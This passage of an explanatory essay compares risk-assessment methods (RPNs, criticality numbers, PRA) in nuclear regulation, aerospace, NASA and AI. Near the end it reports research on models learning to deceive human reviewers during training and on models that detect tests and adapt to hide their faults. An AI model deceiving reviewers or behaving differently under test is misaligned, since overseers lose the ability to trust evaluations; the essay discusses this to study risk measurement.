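In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still allowed its staff to use PRA to compare designs or accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account, but not to make the study's probabilities the principal basis for a regulatory decision. A catalogue entry released by the NRC (2024) summarises a reply to a letter from that month, in which the agency denied withdrawing its support for the study.

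The industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed the study and disagreed with Lewis's group about its risk estimates. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the estimates were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Even a factor of four would change an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 years to one in 5,000.

### Three Mile Island and NUREG-1150

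Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. The Reactor Safety Study had not analysed this plant, but it had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the design rules concentrated on. A single accident couldn't confirm the study's overall risk estimate, but it showed that regulators needed to look at combinations of smaller failures, and interest in PRA grew.

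The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, was published in final form in 1990 and covered five American plants. It answered Lewis's main complaint by carrying uncertainties through the whole calculation. For Surry, a Virginia plant that the 1975 study had also examined, it put the average frequency of core damage from causes inside the plant at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, with a range from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of nearly 20. The study still used panels of experts where data were scarce, but readers could see how much their judgment affected the result.

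In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the deterministic rules and defense in depth. The policy allowed the NRC to remove rules that were stricter than necessary and to justify new ones.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Regulatory Guide 1.174 turned that policy into a procedure for companies that want to change the conditions of a plant's licence. It first appeared in 1998, and the 2018 version is the third revision, according to a list of guides from the NRC. Like all NRC guides, it describes an acceptable method, and companies may propose another.

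The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The guide compares the increase that a change would cause with these values:

| Increase in core damage frequency per year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | The NRC considers the change only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
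| Above 10⁻⁵ | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to large early releases of radioactive material. Both sets derive from the NRC's safety goals, which define acceptable risk as 0.1 per cent of the other risks the public faces. At 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors, roughly the size of the American one, would average one core damage accident per century.

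Suppose the plant with two backup pumps wants permission to keep one out of service for three more days a year. During those days the frequency is 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵:

3/365 × (10⁻⁴ − 1.08 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year

This increase is in the lowest band. Thirty more days would raise the frequency by about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so the plant's operator would also have to show that the total frequency is low enough.

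To be approved, a change with a low figure must also comply with the regulations or come with an exemption request, preserve defense in depth, and keep adequate safety margins. The plant must monitor the change's effects. For common-cause failures, the guide requires a separate qualitative judgment even if the PRA already models them. A company can't justify removing an entire layer of protection just by calculating that it is rarely needed.

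The limits are less rigid than a typical RPN threshold. The guide calls its values "indicative" and the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry". The closer a result is to a line, the more closely the NRC reviews it. The lines are firm only where a company approves its own changes, so it cannot use the uncertainty to justify exceeding a limit.

### Objections to PRA

The most serious objection is that a PRA counts only the scenarios that its analysts include. In 2011 a tsunami at Fukushima in Japan flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. An analysis that covered only faults inside each reactor would have missed both the flood and its effect on several reactors at once. Analysts can add floods and earthquakes to their models, but the 2018 guide acknowledges that there is still no method for modelling the effect of an organisation's performance.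 An FMEA has the same weakness, as the omitted doses in the London hospitals showed, but the weakness is easier to forget in a PRA because the result is a precise figure.

PRAs also suffer from weak data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that risk assessments use error rates for workers that are far lower than operating experience shows. If so, a PRA will underestimate the likelihood of every sequence that depends on the operators. Common-cause failures are so rare that there is little data on them, yet one assumption about them raised the result in the example elevenfold. The usual reply is that a PRA states these assumptions openly, so they can be checked. A reviewer who thinks the shared fraction should be 20 per cent instead of 10 can change it and see the result roughly double. Anyone with a plant's records can compare the mistakes workers actually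 made with those in the model.

A figure such as 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ also looks more precise than current knowledge justifies. NUREG-1150's wide ranges reflect the uncertainty better, but a manager may remember only the average. The NRC cites uncertainty as a reason for allowing only small increases in risk and for requiring safety margins, which protect against errors in the calculation and, to some extent, against accidents that nobody thought of.

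The practical objection to a full PRA is that it takes specialists a great deal of work and needs updating when the plant changes. The NRC therefore adjusts how much analysis it requires to the decision being made, and a simple upper estimate may be enough when the risk is far below the limit. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* describes how a company can establish that its PRA is sound, so that NRC staff can concentrate on key assumptions and on problems raised by peer reviewers. The effort is easy to justify for a reactor that could contaminate a region, but would be much harder to justify for a company that makes fans for car engines.

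### Predictions and the accident record

The accident record is only a rough test of risk estimates. American power reactors have operated for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one severe core accident, at Three Mile Island. That is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but with a single event the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻³. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is well inside that interval, but so are figures several times higher or lower.

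Large power plants worldwide have had three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If every reactor had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be about one in 900. At 10⁻⁴ it would be about one in three. A worldwide average as low as 10⁻⁵ is therefore hard to believe.

This record supports the NRC's 1979 warning against placing high confidence in estimates far below what experience can confirm. It does not refute the PRA of any particular plant, because the three accidents involved very different designs and regulators, and many plants have improved since. The observed rate would also be higher if Fukushima were counted as three accidents rather than one. Engineers can test the parts of a PRA much better than its total, because pumps fail and plants lose outside power often enough for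 the rates to be measured.

### Rules in 2025 and 2026

For most of its history, PRA has supplemented rules written without it. In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to completely revise its regulations, and the agency has since given risk calculations a larger role. The biggest change so far is Part 53, a voluntary set of licensing rules that the NRC (2026) put into effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), PRA is largely complementary under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it affects equipment classification and emergency and security planning.

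Even Part 53 does not strictly require a PRA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis requirements* (2026) allows a PRA, other systematic risk evaluations or a combination. A company must update its analysis at least every five years and use it with other accepted ways of identifying failures. It must also analyse design basis accidents by deterministic methods, relying only on designated safety equipment and the staff actions the rules cover.

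Several guides support the change. In June, the NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) endorsed an industry method for evaluating changes to plants whose licences depend more heavily on PRA. In August, the NRC (2026) reissued a trial guide on judging PRAs for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, to resolve remaining technical issues by testing the guide on real applications. These reactors have little operating history, so their failure data are especially scarce. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), an NRC draft from the same month, proposes ways to set the overall risk measures that Part 53 requires.

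The NRC also proposed changes to the older rules. Power Magazine counted 17 measures in a package issued on 1 July, including risk-informed alternatives to long-standing requirements. The NRC wants to define which events fall within a plant's design basis and which lie beyond it, under the heading "determinate and data-backed thresholds". A further proposal in September would tie earthquake requirements more closely to risk, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

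The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, presented the July package as a way to remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to an NRC press release. In a letter to Nieh dated 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported risk-informed regulation but questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. A PRA can help to estimate that effect, because increases in core damage frequency at one plant can be added up. Ten increases of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each pass as very small, but they total 9 × 10⁻⁶. The effect of less reporting or weaker oversight is much harder to include, because someone would first have to estimate how it changes the rate of failures and mistakes.

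## Aircraft and spacecraft: from lists of critical failures to calculated probabilities

Aerospace had no general rule requiring RPNs, so it had none to withdraw. The American military ranked failures by a number calculated from failure rates, and aircraft regulators set limits on the probability of dangerous failures. NASA kept a long, unranked list of critical parts until the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, and then turned to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Expert scores are still used in European spacecraft standards and in aircraft engine factories.

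### The military criticality number

The best-known successor to MIL-P-1629, the American military's procedure of 1949, is MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Contractors had to put each failure mode into one of four severity categories, from catastrophic (a death, or the loss of an aircraft, ship or other weapon system) to minor (an unscheduled repair). If they had failure rates, they also calculated a criticality number:

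criticality number = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that occur in this mode, β is the chance that the failure mode has the stated effect, and t is the operating time.

The standard works through an example for a part with a basic failure rate of 0.10 per million hours. Three adjustments, for application, environment and quality, raise it to 7.2:

0.10 × 1.5 × 40 × 1.2 = 7.2 failures per million hours

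The mission phase lasts an hour, and β is 0.5. Two failure modes are in the second-worst category, critical, which covers severe injury and the loss of a mission. They account for 30 and 20 per cent of the part's failures:

First mode: 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.08

Second mode: 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 × 1 = 0.72

Total: 1.80 critical failures per million missions

The other half of the part's failures are minor, so this total excludes them. The first two figures can be added because both are expected counts of the same kind of event.

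Analysts keep severity out of the formula and plot the criticality number against the severity category on a matrix, so a frequent minor failure can't get the same score as a rare fatal one. They also leave detection out of the formula, but record on the worksheet how an operator would notice the failure. If nobody would notice it, the analyst must work out what a second failure could do in combination with the first.

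All four factors are measurable, but contractors often had to estimate them. The standard describes β as the analyst's judgment and gives only broad guidance, such as a value between 0.1 and 1 for a "probable loss". If two analysts chose 0.2 and 0.8, their criticality numbers would differ by a factor of four. For this reason, the standard warns that the numbers "should only be used as indicators of relative priorities". They still have an advantage over ratings, because a record of failures and their effects could show which analyst was closer.

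Contractors without failure rates could use five probability levels instead, but these are less satisfactory because the standard defines each level by a failure mode's share of the item's total probability of failure. Suppose one item fails once in a million missions and another fails once in ten. A mode that accounts for a quarter of the first item's failures counts as frequent, while a mode that accounts for 5 per cent of the second's counts as only occasional, even though it occurs 20,000 times as often.

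### Why the Pentagon cancelled the standard

The Defense Department withdrew MIL-STD-1629A on 4 August 1998 and named no successor, according to Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The most likely reason is a general reform of military purchasing. In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to state the performance they needed and rely on commercial standards where possible, instead of prescribing methods in military standards.

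The department cancelled many standards as a result. *Military Specifications and Standards Proposed Cancellation* (1995), a notice in the Commerce Business Daily, listed documents that the responsible offices wanted to cancel and gave acquisition reform as the reason for the review. On 30 July 1998, five days before it cancelled MIL-STD-1629A, the department cancelled its broader standard for reliability programmes. The cancellation notice, PPI's *Reliability Program for Systems and Equipment Development and Production* (1998), refers users to national and international documents.

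MIL-STD-1629A did not use the RPN, so its cancellation was not a rejection of that method. A Defense Department handbook on electronic reliability from the same year even describes the RPN as an alternative to the criticality number. The military did not give up FMECA either. *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (Duphily, 2009) provided new guidance for the Air Force's space programmes more than a decade later.

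### Probability limits for airliners

SAE International published the first civil procedure for FMECA, ARP926, in 1967. Airliner manufacturers now mostly combine FMEA with fault trees under ARP4761, an SAE document from 1996, although some helicopter makers still use FMECA. An SAE committee began revising ARP4761 in 2004, and SAE and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE published the revised version, ARP4761A, in December 2023.

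The analysis starts with functions rather than parts. Engineers ask what would happen if the aircraft lost a function, such as braking, or performed it at the wrong time. They call each such event a failure condition and classify it by severity, which determines how often it may happen:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
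| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Possible injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ |

The strictest limit comes from a rough division that regulators explain in their guidance. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

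10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 was arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total risk would be three times what the regulators intended.

### From an FMEA to a fault tree

FMEA supplies the failure rates for this calculation. A thrust reverser turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. It can cause a crash if it opens in flight. In an invented example, the reverser opens by mistake only if it receives pressure at the wrong time and its lock has already failed.

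The FMEA lists two failures that would apply pressure. A valve leaks open 2 times in a million flight hours, and a controller sends a false command 3 times. Because both failures have the same effect, engineers add their rates in a failure modes and effects summary, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The lock fails once in a million hours, but nobody notices until the next inspection. If mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, a failed lock stays hidden for 500 hours on average. The fault tree joins the lock failure and the false pressure with an "and":

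Lock already failed: 10⁻⁶ × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

Reverser opens in flight: 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This exceeds the limit. Inspecting the lock every 400 hours would reduce the figure to exactly 10⁻⁹, and adding a second lock would reduce it far more. The calculation therefore weights detection in proportion to how long a fault stays hidden, and the airline can use the result to work out how often to inspect.

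Under the airworthiness rules for large airliners, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Engineers also look for common causes of failure. They examine outside events such as bird strikes and bursting engines, then everything that shares a compartment, and finally identical parts that could share a defect.

In 1989, a fan disc burst in the tail engine of a DC-10 over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. The crash killed 112 people. Multiplying the failure rates of the three systems would have made losing all of them look practically impossible, because that calculation assumes that they fail independently.

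Software gets a development assurance level from A to E instead of a failure rate, with A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. The level determines how strictly engineers must develop and test the software, much as the SIL does in industrial electronics.

### Judgment in the severity classes

Every step after the first depends on the severity class, which engineers assign by judgment. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as only major, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. If Boeing had classed the failure condition as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

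Flight records can't confirm the most demanding limits directly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take over 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. The records can still show whether valves, locks and sensors fail as often as engineers assumed, and how pilots respond to real warnings. Wrong assumptions about frequent events, such as a pilot's reaction to a false warning, are therefore easier to correct than those about rare combinations of failures.

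### Why Apollo managers gave up risk estimates

Jones (2019) reports in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that NASA tried to calculate the risk of the moon landings in the 1960s. The team that designed the overall mission expected 30 astronauts to die before three returned safely, even if every element worked at least as well as it ever had. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency cancelled the work.

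Other accounts put more weight on doubts about the numbers. Boyer (2018), a NASA specialist, says people believed the estimated risk was too high. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) gives a lack of statistical data as the apparent reason. These explanations are compatible, since an embarrassing estimate is easier to drop when little data supports it.

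All nine Apollo crews that flew to the moon came back, which would have been almost impossible at the odds the team had calculated. Jones credits intense work on safety, prompted partly by the early estimates and by the fire that killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. The safe returns seemed to prove the sceptics right, but nine are too few to show that the risk was low, since they are statistically compatible with a chance of losing the crew as high as 28 per cent per mission.

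The head of reliability and safety for Apollo nevertheless concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything". NASA kept this attitude when it designed the shuttle, and did not carry out a PRA. Jones blames the absence of risk estimates for design choices such as placing the crew beside the fuel tank, without an escape system for launch. Cost and weight were also reasons for those choices, so a PRA might not have changed them, but with one, managers would have had to accept a stated risk.

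### The shuttle's critical items list

NASA relied on FMEA instead of probabilities. Engineers classified each part by the worst effect its failure could have. Criticality 1 meant that a failure could cause the loss of the crew or vehicle, and 1R meant the same for parts with a backup. Criticality 2 and 2R meant that it could cause the loss of the mission. These parts went on a critical items list, and NASA policy was not to fly with any of them unless managers granted a waiver, as the National Academies explain.

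Each waiver rested on a written argument for keeping the part as it was. The National Research Council found that these arguments often favoured the existing design. The 1982 argument for the shuttle's solid rocket motor, for example, cited successful tests of 1,076 similar joints on the Titan III rocket. It left out the differences between the two designs and the damage engineers had already seen on the rubber rings that sealed the shuttle's joints. Engineers did not update the argument as later flights produced more damage. On a cold morning in January 1986, one of those seals failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

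Before the accident, the list had 2,369 items with a criticality of 1 or 1R. NASA then reviewed the whole shuttle under stricter rules, and the number of these items rose to 4,686. The count for the main engines' turbopump machinery rose from 8 to 67, largely because the new rules required engineers to analyse individual components.

NASA did not rank the items within a category. Its managers argued that all Criticality 1 failures were equally catastrophic and deserved equal attention. The Council replied that equal attention could make the shuttle less safe, because it took time away from the most likely failures. It noted that 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred on the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, and none had the predicted worst effect. For comparison, a PRA of a modern nuclear plant might find millions of accident sequences, of which five to ten account for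 90 per cent of the risk.

NASA's list had too few categories to help managers prioritize among thousands of parts. An RPN ranking has the opposite fault, because it makes finer distinctions than its ratings can support.

The FMEA also did not follow failures across the shuttle. NASA's rules largely confined each analysis to one subsystem. For example, the Council traced what might happen if a device that removed hydrogen from the water supply failed. The FMEA listed a loss of cooling performance and water storage, but not that the cooling equipment might shut down during the return to Earth.

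The Council recommended that NASA rank the items immediately, using the probability of each failure and the probability that it would have the worst effect. NASA had issued a ranking method in June 1987, but the method relied mostly on judgment. Each project manager was to name the 20 items with the greatest risk, and this work might not affect preparations for the next flight. The Council doubted that NASA was taking the task seriously, and it was concerned about ambiguous measures of risk. It called for PRA "at the earliest possible date", to supplement good engineering rather than replace it.

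### Estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He concluded that management "exaggerates the reliability of its product, to the point of fantasy".

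Better figures had been available. Jones describes a contractor's study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid rocket boosters. The NASA office that paid for the study replaced this figure with 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100.

After Challenger, NASA started trial PRAs of a few shuttle systems. By 1995 it had one for the whole vehicle, which estimated the chance of a loss at about 1 in 145 per flight. In a history of this work, Pate-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe FMEA as a first step towards a PRA. The next step is to calculate the probability that the whole system fails, including failures that depend on one another. A part's criticality category can't show how much the part contributes to that probability.

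NASA later applied its most developed model to the shuttle's whole history, in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. It put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia, which is about 1 in 68. The record allows a simple test of the estimates from the 1980s:

| Estimated chance of a loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
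|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | About 39 per cent |

The record almost rules out the managers' estimate and fits the engineers' well. It is a weaker test of the later figures, because the analysts knew about the accidents and had included the lessons in their model. Challenger was the only loss in the first 25 flights, but that is compatible with the estimate of 1 in 10 for early flights. At those odds, the chance of at most one loss in 25 flights is about 27 per cent.

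### What PRA did not fix at NASA

PRA did not prevent the loss of Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that safety staff still often accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, although tools for a fuller assessment were available.

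Models can also omit important failures. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett therefore propose adding a safety margin for unknown and underestimated risks. For example, if a programme can accept a risk of 1 in 300, its designers might have to show a calculated risk of 1 in 600, which leaves half of the acceptable risk for failures the model omits. The margin has to be based on experience with earlier systems, and it is hard to know how far that experience applies to a new design.

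NASA now has procedural requirements for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They distinguish it from hazard analysis, which treats a dangerous event as if it had already occurred, regardless of its likelihood. The critical items list also did not account for likelihood.

### Scores for European spacecraft

European space projects kept using scores. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, a body of space agencies and companies, issued their FMECA standard, ECSS-Q-ST-30-02C, in March 2009. The standard multiplies a severity number from 1 to 4 by a probability number from 1 to 4 to get a criticality number. This is a product of ranks, unlike the American military's criticality number, which is calculated from failure rates.

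The standard's example scale separates its four probability numbers at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Each boundary is a hundred times the one before, so the numbers behave like exponents, and adding them to severity numbers from a logarithmic scale would make more sense than multiplying the two.

The multiplication does little harm here because the standard uses the product mainly to select critical items. A failure mode qualifies if it scores 6 or more or if its consequences are catastrophic, so a catastrophic failure with the lowest probability qualifies even though it scores only 4 × 1 = 4. The rule selects nine of the 16 combinations of severity and probability, which makes it equivalent to a risk matrix with two colours. Anyone who disagrees with the rule can examine each combination.

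For manufacturing and other processes, the same standard adds a detection number from 1 to 4 and multiplies all three numbers. The product is an RPN with shorter scales and a maximum of 64, so European space projects still use RPNs under another name.

### Scores in aero-engine factories

Engine makers also use ratings for manufacturing. General Electric, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and Safran formed a group to give their suppliers common quality rules, which SAE International published as AS13100 in March 2021. Suppliers must carry out a process FMEA, and a companion manual, RM13004, explains how to rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Multiplying these three ratings gives an RPN, and the car industry uses ratings of the same kind to look up its action priorities.

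A process FMEA has a different purpose from an aircraft safety assessment. Suppliers use it to examine how a machine or worker could produce a bad part, such as a disc with a scratched bolt hole, and whether the factory would catch it. A supplier may have no defect rates for a new process. Once production starts, it can count defects and test whether inspectors find deliberately damaged parts, so it has less reason to rely on the original ratings.

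The calculations assume that parts match their design, so manufacturing errors can make the probabilities wrong. Investigators traced the disc burst over Iowa to a flaw that formed when the titanium was made. A crack grew from the flaw for years, and the airline's inspectors missed it. An aircraft's fault tree can include the rate at which discs burst, but the engine maker and its suppliers have to keep that rate low. They still use expert ratings to decide which manufacturing steps need the most attention.

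## Artificial intelligence: expert ratings or calculated probabilities

Researchers use both expert ratings and calculated probabilities to assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some fill in FMEA worksheets and multiply the ratings, as car makers used to. Others estimate the probability and size of the harm an AI system could cause, although they have few failures to count. Developers of the most advanced models mostly test for dangerous abilities and don't measure risk itself. Security engineers faced a similar choice years earlier, when Microsoft ranked software flaws with a score much like the RPN and then stopped using it.

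### Microsoft's DREAD score

Microsoft created DREAD early in its effort to make its software more secure. Engineers rated each flaw on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then combined the ratings into one score. EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?* describes a version in which they add the ratings. A total of 40 to 50 is critical, and 25 to 39 is high.

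Adam Shostack's *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, is the most useful account of DREAD's faults. Shostack had also written about threat-modelling training on Microsoft's own security blog, so this is an insider's view, though not an official one. The post describes teams that fixed everything above an arbitrary line, such as an average of 6.5. That line fell in the middle of the scale, where raters disagreed most and nobody could say what separated a 6 from a 7.

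Discoverability caused the most trouble. A flaw might deserve a 1 on Monday and a 10 on Tuesday, after somebody published it. Suppose that its other four ratings are 7, 7, 7 and 6:

Monday: (7 + 7 + 7 + 6 + 1) ÷ 5 = 5.6

Tuesday: (7 + 7 + 7 + 6 + 10) ÷ 5 = 7.4

The software is the same on both days, but the team has to fix it only on Tuesday. Microsoft also had separate rules for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two rankings repeatedly conflicted. According to Shostack, this led the company to switch to a "bug bar", a table that assigns a severity to each type of flaw and determines which ones a team must fix before release. The car industry later made a similar switch from a score to a table.

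*DREAD Threat Modeling*, a University of Wisconsin course text, names STRIDE as DREAD's successor instead. But STRIDE can't have replaced DREAD by itself, because it only sorts threats into types, such as spoofing and denial of service, and doesn't rank them. The text also says that various companies and government bodies still use DREAD.

### FMEAs of digital health and AI

The RPN is still in use for digital systems. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) applies it to health records, medical images, recordings and the software that processes them. Experts in health information, security and data science rated each failure from 1 to 10 in workshops and review panels. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how well their ratings agreed. It cites a hospital air-quality FMEA from the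 same year that did test the reliability of its ratings, so such a check is feasible.

Five of the results show how the ranking works:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Priority in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach in data from patients | 10 | 8 | 8 | 640 | Critical |
| Software misreads a medical image | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 | High |
| Data arrive in inconsistent formats | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 | Moderate |
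| Backup and recovery are inadequate | 10 | 5 | 5 | 250 | High |
| Somebody alters clinical data | 9 | 8 | 3 | 216 | Moderate |

The experts were supposed to set RPN thresholds, but the paper gives none, and a failure with an RPN of 250 has a higher priority than one with an RPN of 320. Waseem and colleagues also considered closeness to patient care and similar factors, which may explain the difference, but they don't justify the priorities of individual failures.

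Across all 32 rows, severity ranges only from 7 to 10 and occurrence from 5 to 8. Detection ranges from 3 to 8, so it has the most influence on the order. Altered clinical data, for example, rank low mainly because the experts thought routine checks would catch the changes. The car industry's action priority table would not help rank the rows, because it would rate 31 of them as high and the other as medium. This comparison is rough because the rating scales differ.

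Published examples for AI models are often less numerical. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to the training meant to make a model follow human wishes. The failure mode is that the model learns to deceive, because training rewards answers that trick human reviewers. The FMECA step then combines catastrophic severity with "low but non-zero" occurrence to give an extreme risk rating. That occurrence rating could mean one chance in 100 or one in a billion, so severity alone determines the ranking.

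*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses an "AI-FMEA" to link failures to their causes, the signals that reveal them and the controls that limit them. Its examples include changes in the documents a model consults, invented answers, timeouts in connected software and staff who trust the system too much. Engineers can use such a list without scoring the failures, just as hospital teams can benefit from mapping a process even when their RPNs are unreliable.

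Language models can also help write FMEAs of other products. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the models speed up the work and suggest new failures, but rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the results.

### Why the ratings are hard to assign

The occurrence rating depends on what counts as an event. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, harm can be very unlikely in any one interaction but likely over a year of use. Suppose one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, and users hold a billion conversations a year. The older car-industry scale gives harm in a single conversation a 1. It would give at least one case of harm during the year a 10, because about 100 cases are expected and at least one is practically certain.

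Even a clearly defined rate may not stay accurate. *CENTRY* (2026) argues that a model's risk can change with the data, the computing resources and how people use the system. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare a model with a power grid. Engineers can divide a grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they can't easily divide a neural network into parts with known functions. Developers also retrain models and release new versions, so a failure rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. Ordinary software also lacks a hardware-style failure rate, but its engineers can usually inspect the rules it follows.

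Copies of a model also share their faults. Suppose a company uses one copy to check another's work, and each misses one error in ten. If they fail independently, only one error in 100 will get past both. If they miss the same errors, one in ten still will. This is the same common-cause problem as with the nuclear plant's two pumps, and an FMEA row for a single copy can't show it.

Detection is probably the hardest of the three to rate. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but only if it behaves in use as it did in the tests. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers have increasing difficulty with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, and a team might give its best detection rating to the model that best hides its faults.

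Some harms involve no failure. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm caused by an AI system's incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, from harm caused by its competence, such as a highly effective new scam. In the second case the system does exactly what its user wants, so an FMEA of its components would miss the harm, just as it would miss the burns from a radiotherapy machine that works as designed.

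### Probability bands for AI harm

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. Assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. Then they trace the steps between the system and the harm forwards and backwards, much as event trees and fault trees do.

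For each step, the assessors estimate a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, a model might help someone to attack a power grid within the next year:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 1/2 |
| Somebody uses it for an attack | 1/10 |
| The attack causes a deadly blackout | 1/100 |
| All three | 1/2,000 |

The result goes into a likelihood band, most of which are a factor of ten wide. Severity has six levels, defined by deaths, money and other kinds of damage. A table then gives a risk level from 0 to 9. These are four of its nine rows:

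| Probability | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

If the blackout kills about 1,000 people, the scenario has a risk level of 4. The workbook reports the highest level for each group of scenarios. Taking the highest level is a valid use of ranks, but a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline result as a system with 50 of them. A second output, which counts the scenarios in each cell, shows the difference.

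Unlike an RPN, these levels correspond roughly to expected harm. Multiplying the lower limits of the probability and harm bands gives between 0.01 and 0.4 expected deaths for scenarios at level 4, and between 70 and 5,000 for those at level 7. The order isn't perfect, since a one in ten chance of 700 deaths (70 expected deaths) is level 7, while a one in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths (350 expected deaths) is level 6.

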